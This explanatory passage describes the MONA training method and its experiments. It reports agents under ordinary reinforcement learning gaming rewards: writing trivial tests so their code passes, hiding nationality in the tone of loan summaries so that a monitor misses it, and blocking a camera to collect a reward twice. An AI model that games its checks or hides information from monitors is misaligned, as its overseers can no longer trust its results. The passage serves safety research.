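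$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \big(r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)\big).$$

This is training with γ = 0, except that the foresight comes from the overseer's approval. In the two-button problem, an overseer could give the test an approval of 0.11, the test's expected benefit to the final press. The actual result of that press would not affect the credit for the test.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that under MONA, an agent has an incentive to use each action to influence that action's own reward and approval, but not any later state or reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning creates an incentive to influence all of them. They compare the two methods in three environments with the same rewards.

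In one environment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A language model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much they covered. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced correct but trivial tests and code that passed them without solving the problem. The agent trained with MONA had a lower training reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests, because its test-writing step got no reward for making the coding step easy.

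In another experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then made a decision from the rewritten text. In the artificial data, nationality always predicted the correct answer, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to encode nationality in the tone of the rewritten text, describing the same finances favourably for one applicant and critically for another. A monitor that penalised mentions of nationality didn't catch this. The agent trained with MONA scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing an applicant's nationality didn't affect its decisions.

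The most direct evidence comes from a small grid world in which Farquhar and colleagues varied the optimisation horizon. An agent earns a reward for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects this. The agent can collect the reward twice if it uses one box to block the camera. Agents became more likely to do so as the horizon grew. When the approval was noisy, agents with very short horizons could not do the task reliably, but those with an intermediate horizon still performed well without blocking the camera.

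The approval must not depend on what happens next. In one version of the loan task, a frozen copy of the model finished the episode, and the copy's result served as the approval for the summary. The agent again learned to hide nationality in the summary, because this helped the frozen copy decide. An overseer who only predicts an action's usefulness avoids this problem but can't reward a good plan that nobody foresees. Farquhar and colleagues therefore expect MONA to reduce performance in some cases, and they don't recommend it for current systems.

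MONA also does not prevent single-step reward hacking. The coding agent could still copy the expected test results into its program. And a model can still use longer-term plans it learned in earlier training, since MONA only removes the incentive to learn new ones.

A Redwood Research post considers how MONA might change a model's motives. With a single final reward, a model motivated to maximise the return for its current action behaves exactly like one motivated to maximise the score for the whole rollout. MONA gives different actions different returns, so it favours the first motive. A model with that motive might be safer, because it could do little to take control in a single action. According to the post, however, the model might still coordinate its successive actions, and MONA could instead produce a mixture of other motives.
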